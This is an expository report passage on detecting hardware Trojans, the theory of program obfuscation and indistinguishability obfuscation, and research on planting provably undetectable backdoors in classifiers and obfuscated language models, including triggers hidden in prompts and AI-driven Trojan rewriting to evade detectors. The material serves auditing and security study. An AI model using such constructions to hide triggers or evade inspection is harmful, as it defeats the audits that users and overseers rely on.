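Some circuits, such as encryption accelerators, should give the same result for the same input whatever they processed earlier. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to check such circuits by comparing two copies of one design. The copies receive the same inputs but may start from any internal state. If a Trojan waits for a sequence of events, the solver can start one copy with the Trojan already triggered and the other with it dormant, then look for any difference in their later behaviour. The method found every such Trojan in the accelerators of a public collection, without a specification.

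The comparison works only for circuits whose results should not depend on their history, and only for triggers that build up over time. If a single input sets off the payload immediately, both copies misbehave in the same way and there is no difference to detect.

Other tools search for suspicious patterns. A 2025 contest asked teams to find ten known types of Trojan in 60 netlists, 20 of which were clean. The five best teams cleared only 70% of the clean designs. At that rate, if one design in a thousand had a Trojan, an auditor would investigate about 300 clean designs for each real case.

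Nader Tehrani and colleagues later did better with hand-written rules, which correctly classified 19 of the 20 clean designs as Trojan-free and located nearly all the Trojan gates in the others. A small language model that they trained on the contest's examples labelled far too many harmless gates as malicious. But the hand-written rules describe Trojans whose design the contest had published, and several rules rely on related wires having similar names. A supplier could remove those names, as Efe and colleagues did with their netlists.

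AI can also help attackers avoid detection. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) reports that a system called TrojanGYM kept rewriting Trojans until 83% of them got past detectors based on neural networks.

A more promising approach may be to have a capable model read the circuit and explain it. Efe and colleagues tested something close to this. They added logic that kept a circuit from working until it received a secret sequence of inputs, and Haiku identified a working sequence from the netlist in 52 of 60 replies. A Trojan's trigger is similar logic, but Haiku was looking for a sequence known to exist, and an auditor usually won't know whether there is a trigger to find.

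### Radio chips that nobody can explain

The Princeton wireless circuits mentioned earlier, published in December 2024, are opaque even though nobody wanted to hide anything. According to *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips*, Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu, Aggraj Gupta and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how a structure would handle radio signals. An evolutionary algorithm then produced variations and tested their fitness. The handful of designs that the team manufactured worked.

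People usually build a wireless chip one component at a time. Sengupta, the team's leader, says in *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* (Electronics Online) that the AI instead treats the chip as a single artefact. The resulting design may have no separate parts for an engineer to recognise.

In August 2025 Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a $10 million project, led by Sengupta with government and industry partners, to automate the design of wireless chips. A later summary by the newsletter AInauten, *AI Is Designing Radio Chips That Humans Couldn’t Even Imagine*, describes the team's AI as searching for the overall architecture and the settings of individual devices as well as the shapes of the metal.

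The strange metal shapes are less worrying for an auditor than they look. A passive piece of metal has no memory and no switches, so it can't wait for a secret sequence of bits. An engineer can measure its response across a range of frequencies and compare the results with the specification, although this could miss an unwanted response at an untested frequency. The ordinary transistor circuits on the same chip are a greater risk, because they can contain a trigger. If AI designs those circuits too and nobody can explain them either, an auditor will find it much harder to tell a Trojan from a part that merely looks odd.

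## What mathematical obfuscation can and cannot hide

Ordinary obfuscators and logic locks make a product harder to analyse, but a better tool may defeat them at any time. In a 2002 essay, Barak calls this "fuzzy security". Somebody builds an obfuscator, an industry adopts it, somebody breaks it, and a new one takes its place. Testing an obfuscator before adopting it doesn't help much, because testers can imitate normal users but not an attacker whose method nobody has foreseen. Cryptographers prefer to define exactly what an attacker must be unable to learn, and then prove that a method meets that definition.

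### Virtual black-box obfuscation

Ideally, having the code of an obfuscated program would be no more useful than being able to run it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper from 2001, call this virtual black-box obfuscation. Their obfuscator O takes a circuit C and produces a new circuit O(C) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. In addition, for every efficient attacker A there must be an efficient simulator S such that

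|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

The attacker reads the obfuscated code and answers some yes-or-no question about the program, with 1 meaning yes. The simulator tries to give the same answer but can only run C on inputs of its choice, as the superscript indicates. A negligible amount is one that shrinks as quickly as computational indistinguishability requires. So someone who can only run the program can find out anything that they could have found out by reading the obfuscated code.

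Barak and colleagues limited the attacker to answering yes-or-no questions because they wanted to show that even the weakest reasonable definition is impossible to meet. If the attacker could output anything, it could simply output the obfuscated program, which a tester often cannot produce, and the definition would fail for a trivial reason.

### The impossibility proof

The proof uses two short programs. A and B are now secret 256-bit numbers, which the supplier chose at random.

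```python
def c(x):
    return B if x == A else 0

def d(program):
    return 1 if program(A) == B else 0
```

The function `c` returns B if its input is A, and 0 otherwise. The function `d` takes another program as its input, runs it on A, and reports whether the result is B. (In the full proof `d` also has a time limit, in case the other program never stops.)

Suppose an auditor has obfuscated versions of both. Because they still do what the originals did, the auditor can run the obfuscated `d` with the obfuscated `c` as its input and get 1, without understanding either program. If the supplier had replaced `c` with a dummy that always returns 0, the result would have been 0, unless B happened to be 0. An auditor who has the code can therefore easily tell the real `c` from the dummy.

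With black-box access, noticing the difference is practically impossible. The auditor can send numbers to `c` and programs to `d`, but can't send `c` to `d` without having its code. A number sent to `c` gets a non-zero answer only if it is A, and a program the auditor has written gets a 1 from `d` only if it happens to turn A into B. Each attempt has about one chance in 10^77 of succeeding, so even after a billion billion attempts, the chance of having noticed any difference would be only about one in 10^59. An auditor who has the code can therefore learn something that black-box access would not reveal, however well the supplier has obfuscated the code.

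Barak and colleagues needed two more steps to turn this pair into a single circuit. They first joined the two programs into one, with an extra input bit that selects which program runs. Anyone with the code can separate them again by fixing that bit at 0 or 1.

The other step deals with length. A circuit accepts inputs of a fixed length, and the obfuscated `c` may be too long to fit into `d`. This step therefore replaces `d` with a circuit that outputs A in encrypted form, performs single logic operations on encrypted bits, and checks whether a final encrypted result equals B. The auditor can now work through `c` one gate at a time, whatever its size. Someone without the code for `c` gets only encrypted bits they can't use.

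The encryption requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that these exist, but the result does not rest on any hardness assumption. The proof works if one-way functions exist. Barak and colleagues also showed that an efficient virtual black-box obfuscator could itself be used to make a one-way function, so if one-way functions don't exist, neither do efficient obfuscators of this kind.

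If one-way functions do exist, obfuscation can leak much more than one bit. Barak and colleagues constructed programs whose entire source code anyone can recover from any equivalent program, even though black-box access reveals almost nothing about a chosen bit of that code. Giving the obfuscator unlimited computing time or letting it make rare mistakes doesn't help.

### What the theorem leaves open

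Obfuscation can still be useful. The theorem rules out a method that turns every program into a virtual black box, but some programs can get this protection. Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as somewhat contrived, and few commercial products accept other programs as input and test them for a secret.

A password checker is a simple program that obfuscation can protect. It can store the password's hash, a scrambled value that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, instead of the password itself. The program then hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) reviews proofs that this works if the hash behaves like a perfectly random function, and other constructions that rely on specific hardness assumptions instead. Someone who reads the code can still test guesses, but they could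 already do that by running the program.

The theorem also doesn't show how long a practical obfuscator will resist attack. The combinations of layers that Opus 4.6 could not undo on a budget of a few dollars were not virtual black boxes, and a supplier who only wants to delay a rival doesn't need that much protection.

The theorem is partly good news for auditors. Assuming again that one-way functions exist, Barak and colleagues showed that reading a circuit can reveal a property of its behaviour that is infeasible to determine by running it, if the reader knows that the circuit belongs to a certain family. This disproves, for such readers, a version of Rice's theorem for circuits under which any property that is infeasible to determine by running a circuit is also infeasible to determine by reading it. If that were true, the code would be of little use to an auditor who wanted a general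 method for judging behaviour. Barak and colleagues left the version for all circuits open.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

In the same paper, Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker goal that their proof does not rule out, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Take any two circuits C0 and C1 of equal size, with C0(x) = C1(x) for every input x. An obfuscator meets the definition if it preserves what each circuit does and, for every efficient test D,

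|Pr[D(iO(C0)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(C1)) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ)

The test receives one obfuscated circuit and outputs 0 or 1. The supplier can raise the security parameter λ for more protection, and negl(λ) is a negligible function of λ. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) uses a stricter form in which the test may also run on a quantum computer.

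The circuits must be the same size because a longer circuit may produce a longer result, and an auditor could then tell them apart by length. The supplier can easily meet this requirement by padding the shorter circuit with useless gates. An efficient obfuscator also generally has to make random choices. If it always turned C0 into one result and C1 into another, an auditor could obfuscate both and see which result matched the product.

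The functions `is_balanced` and `q` from the start of this report illustrate the definition. Suppose a supplier converts both into circuits for 20-digit strings, pads them to the same size and obfuscates one of them. No efficient test can identify which one was obfuscated with noticeably better odds than guessing. The supplier therefore gains nothing by scrambling the code by hand before obfuscating it.

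This may look like a weak guarantee, because it concerns only pairs of programs that do the same thing. But Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that an efficient iO method is also the best possible obfuscator, in that its output reveals no more than any other program of similar size that computes the same function. The argument is short:

1. Let Best(C) be the output of the best obfuscator anyone could devise for the circuit C, and pad C until it is as large as Best(C).
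2. The padded C and Best(C) have the same size and function, so no efficient test can tell them apart after iO.
3. Applying iO to Best(C) can't reveal anything that Best(C) did not, because anyone who had Best(C) could have applied iO to it themselves.
4. Applying iO to the padded C therefore hides at least as much as Best(C) does.

"Best possible" means only that iO hides as much as any other method can. If every program that computes a function reveals a certain secret, the output of iO will reveal it too. This is true of the programs in the impossibility proof, so neither iO nor any other method can hide their secrets.

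### From a definition to a construction

In their paper, Barak and colleagues saw only "very slight" hope that anyone could achieve iO efficiently. The first plausible method for general programs came from Garg and colleagues in 2013. Its core turns a simple circuit into a sequence of pairs of matrices. Each input bit selects one matrix from a pair, and the product of the selected matrices gives the output. To hide the individual steps, the obfuscator inserts a random matrix R and its inverse between neighbouring matrices:

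M1 × M2 = (M1 × R) × (R⁻¹ × M2)

The reader sees only the two bracketed matrices. Each looks random on its own, and together they reveal only their product, which is unchanged. A real program needs more protection, because a reader could combine matrices selected by different inputs. Garg and colleagues prevented that with a new kind of encoding, whose security depended on a complicated and little-studied assumption.

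In August 2020, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* how to construct iO for all polynomial-size circuits from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes.

| Assumption | What must be hard |
|---|---|
| Learning with errors | Solving a system of linear equations when each has a small random error |
| Learning parity with noise | Solving a similar system in which most equations are exact but a few are badly wrong |
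| Simple pseudorandom generator | Telling the generator's long output from random bits, although each output bit depends on only a few bits of a short random seed |
| Symmetric external Diffie–Hellman | Telling g^(ab) from a random element when given g, g^a and g^b, in either of two linked groups of the kind used in elliptic-curve cryptography |

Under the theorem, iO exists if all four problems are subexponentially hard. This means the problems must resist even attackers who have considerably more than polynomial time.

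Jain and Jin explain in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence* why such proofs tend to need this extra strength. A security proof usually shows that anyone who could tell two obfuscated programs apart could also solve a hard problem. But if the programs differ on one input and the attacker knows which, the attacker can tell them apart by running them on that input, without solving anything hard. The proof must therefore establish that the two programs are equivalent, and proofs for general iO had done this by going through the inputs one at a time. With 256 input bits, that means 2^256 steps, and the assumptions have to be strong enough to compensate for that many steps.

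An auditor comparing a product with a trusted version has the same difficulty, because there may be no efficient way to check that two programs give the same output for every input. Jain and Jin avoid checking every input for programs that come with a short mathematical proof of equivalence. They use the proof to transform one circuit into the other through a series of changes, each affecting so few gates that it is easy to check.

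For now, iO is a theoretical result. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, expected simple calculations to take days, and Vitalik (2026), in *Obfuscation*, still calls the running time "literally galactic". On the assumptions behind iO, Wheatley (2026), in *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation about AI's ability*, reports that rumours spread in November 2026 that AI had broken widely used encryption, but that no one had published such a break.

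### Why iO does not make every program unreadable

The definition of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) doesn't require the output to be incomprehensible, although the name suggests it. An obfuscator could meet the definition by replacing every program with the smallest equivalent one. Obfuscating C0 or C1 would then give the same program, so no test could reveal which one the supplier had started with. Barak and colleagues used a similar method to show that iO exists if there is no limit on the obfuscator's running time.

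Whether that could be done efficiently depends on whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer efficiently. NP is the class for which it can efficiently check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. As Komargodski, Moran and colleagues, in *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation*, point out, if P equalled NP, iO would exist. An obfuscator could work like this:

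1. "Do these two circuits ever give different outputs?" is a question in NP, because one input on which they differ proves that the answer is yes. If P equals NP, a computer can answer it efficiently.
2. "Is there an equivalent circuit of at most this size?" is then also in NP, because the computer can use step 1 to check any circuit that somebody proposes. It can answer this question efficiently too, and so find the smallest possible size.
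3. The computer finds the circuit itself by asking whether some equivalent circuit of that size has a description beginning with 0, then fixing the next bit in the same way, and so on to the end.

Given `q`, this obfuscator would act as a deobfuscator. The smallest equivalent circuit would leave out the number `s` that sends the program from step to step, because it would need extra gates. A minimal circuit can still be hard to understand, as the radio chips show, but no part of it is there only to confuse. Goldwasser and Rothblum note that for some functions, a small equivalent circuit reveals a lot of information.

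If P equalled NP, hidden triggers would also be easy to find. An auditor with a precise, efficiently checkable specification could efficiently determine whether any input makes the program violate it. One-way functions would not exist, so most modern cryptography would fail, but indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) could still satisfy its formal definition.

The ability to hide secrets therefore comes from combining iO with problems that are hard to solve. Suppose a program receives every message encrypted twice, once under each of two keys, and needs only one key to read it. One version of the program contains the first key, and an equivalent version contains the second. If a reader could extract the first key from the obfuscated first version, the same method would fail on the obfuscated second version, which doesn't contain that key. The reader could then tell the two versions apart,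 which iO rules out. The first key must therefore stay hidden, as long as the encryption is secure.

Komargodski and colleagues showed that if iO exists and efficient randomised algorithms fail on some NP problem at all large enough input sizes, then one-way functions also exist. One-way functions therefore don't have to be assumed separately, though some hardness still does.

### What an auditor can still recover

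The most complete loss for an auditor is evidence of purpose. Here are two invented ways to write a rule like the Fiat 500X's timer, which cut back cleaning of the exhaust catalyst after 1,600 seconds:

```python
def clean_often(seconds):
    return seconds <= 1600

def clean_often(seconds):
    official_test = 1200
    safety_margin = 400
    return seconds <= official_test + safety_margin
```

The second version is incriminating because it shows that the programmer calculated the limit from the length of the official test. But both versions behave identically, so after iO no efficient method can reveal which one the supplier wrote. An ordinary compiler might erase this particular clue by discarding the names and adding the two numbers in advance. iO hides every difference that doesn't affect the output, however large or complicated.

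An auditor trying to establish the intent behind an obfuscated product would have only its behaviour and outside records to go on. Suppose the supplier also provided readable source code, and the auditor reproduced the product by repeating the obfuscation, which with iO also requires the obfuscator's random choices. This would show what the product does but not why, because the supplier could have rewritten an incriminating version as an innocent one before obfuscating it.

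A watermark identifying a program's maker may disappear in the same way. Barak and colleagues showed that efficient iO defeats any watermark that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged (given a natural condition on the size of marked programs). A marked program and an unmarked copy padded to the same size do the same thing, so after iO no efficient detector can tell them apart. An auditor then couldn't use such a watermark to trace a program to the company or AI system that wrote it. A mark in the program's behaviour, such as the secret trigger and response that Ma and colleagues used to identify copied models, can survive.

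The supplier's method is harder to protect than its purpose. Barak and colleagues imagine that Alice has discovered a faster way to factor large numbers and wants to sell a program that uses it to break RSA encryption, without revealing the method. Virtual black-box obfuscation would protect the method unless a buyer could work it out from the program's answers. iO guarantees protection only if some equivalent program of similar size does not reveal the method, and there may be no such program. A company whose product's value lies in one exceptionally efficient algorithm is in Alice's position, so even a practical version of iO might not protect what it most wants to keep from rivals.

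Obfuscation can't hide what a program does on an input the auditor can specify, because the auditor can run the program on that input. If Volkswagen had protected its engine software with perfect indistinguishability obfuscation, the road tests would still have exposed the excess emissions. Statistical testing works equally well on obfuscated and readable programs.

A few well-chosen tests can reveal everything about some programs, such as `order_price`, the pricing function with a bulk discount. If a rival guesses that the function has a single discount threshold below a million units, they can find it with about 20 queries, since each query can halve the range. A few more queries will reveal the unit price and the discount. No obfuscator can prevent this without changing the prices.

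The danger is inputs the auditor can't find. The backdoored version of `is_balanced` differs from the clean one only on a single secret string of 77 digits, so the definition of iO doesn't directly cover the pair. Barak and colleagues therefore defined a stronger goal, differing-inputs obfuscation, under which anyone who could tell two obfuscated programs apart could also find an input on which they differ. With a well-chosen trigger, ordinary iO can be enough to make detecting the backdoor in the code about as hard as guessing the 77 digits.

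## Hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection can find

A bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications based on each applicant's name, age, income and address, and the amount requested. Before accepting the classifier, the bank tests it on past applications that the company has never seen and finds it as accurate as promised. But the company secretly knows how to alter any application slightly, perhaps by changing the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company can now sell guaranteed approval to people the bank would have turned down.

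Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use this example to ask whether the bank could discover the backdoor. They prove that testing alone need not reveal it, whatever kind of classifier the bank buys. For a few kinds, the bank can't find it efficiently even with access to every weight. Both results assume that certain computational problems are hard to solve.

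### What undetectable means

An honest supplier runs a training algorithm, Train, and delivers the resulting classifier h. A dishonest supplier has two algorithms of its own:

- **Backdoor** takes the place of Train. It produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key.
- **Activate** takes any input x and the key, and returns a slightly different input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

Here +1 means "approve" and −1 means "reject", so the minus sign reverses the decision.

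The backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers that Backdoor produces are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train produces. For black-box undetectability, every efficient test A must satisfy

|Pr[A^h = 1] − Pr[A^h̃ = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

The superscript again marks black-box access. White-box undetectability requires the same condition to hold when the test receives the classifier's full description, including every weight. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this guarantee is stronger because an auditor who has the weights can run every test that an auditor without them could.

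An undetectable backdoor can't noticeably lower the classifier's accuracy, or the bank would discover the problem in its first trial. Inputs that trigger the backdoor must therefore be extremely rare among ordinary applications. The definition also compares Backdoor with one particular Train, so a backdoor that is undetectable among models trained with one method might be detectable among models trained with another.

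### A trigger that only its owner can produce

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple backdoor that needs no cryptography. The classifier computes a checksum, a short string of bits that depends on all the numbers in the input. The classifier behaves normally unless the checksum equals a secret value, in which case it gives whatever answer the supplier wants. If the checksum has 128 bits, the supplier can make any input trigger the backdoor by changing at most 128 of the input's numbers.

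Any one test has a 1 in 2^128 chance of matching the secret value, and a failed test rules out only that one value. Suppose the bank runs 2^40 tests, or about a trillion. Its chance of setting off the backdoor is at most

2^40 / 2^128 = 1 / 2^88

which is about one in 3 × 10^26. For an even chance it would need 2^127 tests, far more than any computer could run.

Anyone who can read the classifier can easily defeat this version, because the secret value is in it. Someone who saw enough altered applications could also work out the value and use it to alter others. To prevent that, Goldwasser and colleagues replace the checksum with a digital signature, which software companies use to show that an update comes from them. The signer can sign any message with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't efficiently produce a valid one for a new message, even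 after seeing many others.

The backdoored classifier treats one part of its input as a message m and another part as a possible signature σ:

- If σ is a valid signature of m, it gives the answer that the supplier has encoded in m.
- Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original classifier h.

A tester sees a difference between the two classifiers only by submitting a valid signature, so any efficient test that could tell them apart would also be a way to forge signatures. Secure signature schemes exist if one-way functions do, so under that assumption the construction works for every training procedure. At 128-bit security, where the best attack takes about 2^128 steps, a trillion tests have roughly a 1 in 2^88 chance of revealing a difference, however they are chosen.

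The supplier's customers can't forge signatures either, so someone who buys one altered application learns nothing that would help them alter another. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor non-replicable.

If the bank reads the weights, it still can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, because the classifier contains only the public key. But it can find the signature check, which remains explicit in the weights and is easily discovered by white-box inspection, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026). A loan classifier has no obvious reason to check signatures, so the bank could reject it for that reason alone.

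The input must also be large enough to hold the signature, which is several hundred bits long in common schemes. A photograph has many digits that can be changed without anyone noticing, but a loan application with five fields has very few, so this backdoor would be harder to hide in the bank's classifier than in an image classifier.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

For a backdoor that survives reading, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to random Fourier features, a training method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer:

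h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here x is the list of numbers that describes an applicant, and gᵢ·x means multiplying each number in gᵢ by the corresponding number in x and adding the results. The method draws every gᵢ from a normal distribution and every bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, then keeps them fixed. Training sets only the weights wᵢ.

A dishonest supplier can follow this method faithfully, on the bank's own data, and tamper only with the random draw of the gᵢ. The supplier picks a secret list of numbers k, and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half, such as 3.5. Adding k to an application then shifts each cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign. For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ was 0.1 before the change,

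cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81 and cos(2π × 3.6) = −0.81

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the sum does too, and a rejection becomes an approval. This works whatever weights training produced, unless the application was almost exactly on the borderline.

To detect the tampering, an auditor has to tell the supplier's gᵢ from honest ones. Plotted as points, honest draws form a round cloud, while tampered ones form a stack of thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. The layers would be obvious in a three-dimensional plot, but in hundreds of dimensions they show up only when the points are measured along the direction of k, which the auditor doesn't know. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues proved in 2021 that detecting such layers is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to resist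 quantum computers relies on the same problems, and a later section discusses whether they are still hard.

Suppose an efficient detector could tell backdoored classifiers from clean ones. Anyone with a batch of points of unknown origin could use them as the gᵢ, train a classifier in the usual way and run the detector on it. The result would reveal whether the points came from a round cloud or from pancakes. If no efficient method can tell these two sources apart, no such detector exists. This covers detectors not yet invented as well as the statistical tests researchers already use to look for backdoors.

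It also means the bank can't protect itself just by making the supplier prove it ran the right algorithm on the right data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers.

This backdoor is easy to replicate. A customer who has an application from before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k, which works on every other application.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more serious weakness, which it credits to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Many classifiers have adversarial examples, which are inputs they misjudge after a small, carefully chosen change. In the paper's construction, an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Honestly trained classifiers of this type must have the same weakness, because otherwise the outsider's search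 would distinguish them from backdoored ones. The backdoor is therefore still undetectable, but it gives its owner little power that a determined outsider lacks.

### Which models the white-box proof covers

The proof for random Fourier features applies only to networks with one hidden layer of random features that training does not change. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction, based on a different hardness assumption, for one-hidden-layer networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that both constructions need weights drawn from a known random distribution, which is the auditor's baseline for comparison. An already trained model has no such baseline.

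The theorem doesn't cover large language models trained in the usual way, because they have many layers and training adjusts the weights in all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted in a network's random starting weights could survive such training and remain undetectable.

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the white-box result to networks of any depth, but with restrictions that still exclude ordinary language models. The first layer must be random, stay fixed during training, and compress the input from n numbers to m, where m is much smaller than n. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, so that small differences stay small and large ones stay large.

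Their backdoor makes the model give nearly the same output for two different inputs, whereas the bank's makes it give different outputs for two similar ones. The supplier picks a secret pattern z and draws the first layer so that z nearly vanishes when it passes through. Adding z to any input then hardly changes the output, which could cause false matches in a system that screens images, for instance.

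Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could distinguish the tampered network from an honest one with an advantage of only about √(m/n), so this part of the result needs no hardness assumption. The result relies on an assumption about lattices only to show that outsiders can't find similar pairs themselves. In tests on single layers with 100 inputs, the secret pattern produced an output of about 10^-10, where zero would be a perfect match. The best of three search algorithms got no lower than 0.03.

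These tests used a backdoor too strong for the theorem's statistical guarantee to hold, although Bogdanov and colleagues think detecting it may still be infeasible in practice. The guarantee is also weak for small networks. Their demonstration on pictures of clothing compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and √(256/784) is 0.57, which guarantees very little. They leave the exact figure for such cases to future work.

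### The general argument from iO

Indistinguishability obfuscation can hide a trigger in any program, not just in networks with random layers. Its guarantee covers only programs that behave identically, which a backdoored program and a clean one do not. The proof therefore connects the two through a third program, which has a trigger that no input can set off.

The construction needs a pseudorandom generator, which is a function that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. Suppose this one turns a 128-bit seed into a 256-bit string.

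Let C be the clean program and r a string of 256 bits. The program C_r applies the generator to part of its input and compares the result with r. If they match, it does something hidden. Otherwise it does exactly what C does. The argument has three steps:

1. **An unreachable trigger changes nothing.** Choose r completely at random. The generator has only 2^128 possible seeds, so it can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings. The chance that r is one of them is at most 1 in 2^128. If it isn't, no input can ever match, and C_r does the same as C on every input.
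2. **iO hides the difference between the two.** Pad C until it is as large as C_r. The two programs then have the same size and function, so no efficient test can tell iO(C) from iO(C_r).
3. **The generator hides whether the trigger is reachable.** Now let the supplier choose a secret seed s and set r to the string that the generator produces from s. The supplier can set off the hidden behaviour by putting s in the input. Suppose that an auditor could tell this obfuscated program from the one in step 2. Given a string of unknown origin, the auditor could use it as r, build and obfuscate C_r, and run the same test. That would distinguish the generator's output from random strings, which no efficient test can do.

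In short,

iO(C) ≈ iO(C_r with r random) ≈ iO(C_r with r made from s)

where ≈ means "computationally indistinguishable". The first program is clean and the last has a working backdoor.

Without obfuscation, a reader would see the comparison with r and have good reason to be suspicious, but still could not efficiently determine whether anything would ever match r.

The supplier of a backdoored program needs a problem that is hard for almost every random choice of secret, and a pseudorandom generator provides one. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, consider a more obvious trigger, the solution to a difficult logical formula. An honest program would contain a formula with no solution, and a backdoored one would contain a formula with a solution that only the supplier knows. Deciding whether a formula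 has a solution is hard in general, but this only means that no known efficient method works for all formulas. Some auditor might still solve a particular formula easily, for instance by happening to try the right solution.

### Obfuscated neural networks and language models

Kalavasis and colleagues apply this argument to neural networks. In their account, an honest supplier trains a network by any method, converts it into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit with iO and converts the result back into a network. The conversions introduce rounding errors, which the supplier can make as small as it likes. A dishonest supplier does the same but adds a trigger to the circuit before obfuscating it.

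The trigger is in the least significant digits of the input, so an altered loan application may differ only slightly from the original. The circuit also checks for a digital signature. The resulting backdoor combines the advantages of both constructions from 2022, because nobody can find it by reading the weights and nobody who sees altered inputs can make new ones.

| Construction | Training it applies to | What the auditor may see | Non-replicable |
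|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | Answers only | Yes |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | That method only | All weights | No |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, classifiers | Any, followed by iO | All weights | Yes |

Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that the guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) was too weak to make their signature backdoor undetectable to someone with the weights. The result from Kalavasis and colleagues is consistent with that warning because it uses a different standard of comparison. Their backdoored network looks like an honest network that has been through iO, not like one straight from training. A bank that received either of these obfuscated networks would know at once that the supplier had obfuscated it.

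The construction requires a further assumption for language models, because their input is text, which has no least significant digits in which to hide a seed. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the supplier has a steganographic function, which hides a secret message in an ordinary-looking one. Their example is a code in which a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1, but they don't construct a function that would work reliably. With such a function, the supplier can build a model that contains both an honest and a malicious language model. The malicious one takes over when the prompt contains the hidden seed.

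As before, an auditor with all the weights could not efficiently distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one obfuscated in the same way. But the language-model version has not been proved non-replicable, so someone who obtained a working prompt might be able to reuse its secret. The theorem also doesn't cover language models whose suppliers skipped the obfuscation, including those on sale today. Bogdanov and colleagues describe constructions based on indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as far from practical.

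### Why obfuscation need not look suspicious

Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest suppliers also have good reasons to obfuscate their models, so a bank that refused every obfuscated model would turn away honest suppliers too. A company that hands over its weights risks revealing its methods to competitors, and possibly some of its training data, which may include private information about its users. Many companies avoid this by keeping their best models on their own computers and selling only the answers. With effective obfuscation, they could hand over the models instead, and customers would pay for the computing. Kalavasis and colleagues compare this to Microsoft Office, which Microsoft distributes as compiled code without the source.

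A software supplier might scramble its code for a commercial reason, such as preventing copying. A dishonest supplier can truthfully give that reason while also using the scrambling to hide a trigger for hidden behaviour.

Kalavasis and colleagues somewhat overstate the commercial case for obfuscation. They suggest that successful obfuscation would reveal no more than the model's answers do. That would require virtual black-box obfuscation, which is impossible for programs in general. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) has a weaker guarantee, which might not protect a company's methods. A backdoor needs only this weaker guarantee, so iO may be more dependable for hiding a trigger than for protecting a trade secret.

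### Whether a worst-case result matters in practice

All these backdoors require a supplier who knows some cryptography and intends to deceive. The theorems don't show that ordinary training produces undetectable triggers by accident, or that most attackers would make this much effort. An attacker who plants a backdoor by corrupting the training data may well leave statistical traces, and Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted this way are unlikely to be undetectable.

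This is a good reason not to assume that undetectable backdoors are common. It is less reassuring to an auditor who has to certify a product from a supplier it doesn't trust, because the supplier chooses the method. The supplier doesn't need luck either, because in the constructions that use random features or iO, almost any random choice of secret gives a backdoor that is hard to detect. The "worst case" requires only a dishonest and competent supplier, which is what an audit is supposed to deal with.

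Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions, and that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must accept the risk. The conclusion about risk is reasonable, but the claim of impossibility is too broad. An auditor with the weights can see the signature check in the signature-based construction. The other constructions are undetectable only among models that have untrained random layers or have been through indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), and the auditor can refuse both kinds. For models that come straight from ordinary training, Kalavasis and colleagues think a general proof that backdoors can be hidden from an auditor with the weights is unlikely.

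Bogdanov and colleagues describe two 2026 papers on modern image classifiers, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. The first gives an undetectability result for classifiers that are already trained. The second reports that its backdoors survived several defences in experiments. It also cites an earlier language-model backdoor whose trigger no efficient adversary can find, even with access to the weights. That backdoor isn't fully undetectable, so an auditor might still recognise that something was there.

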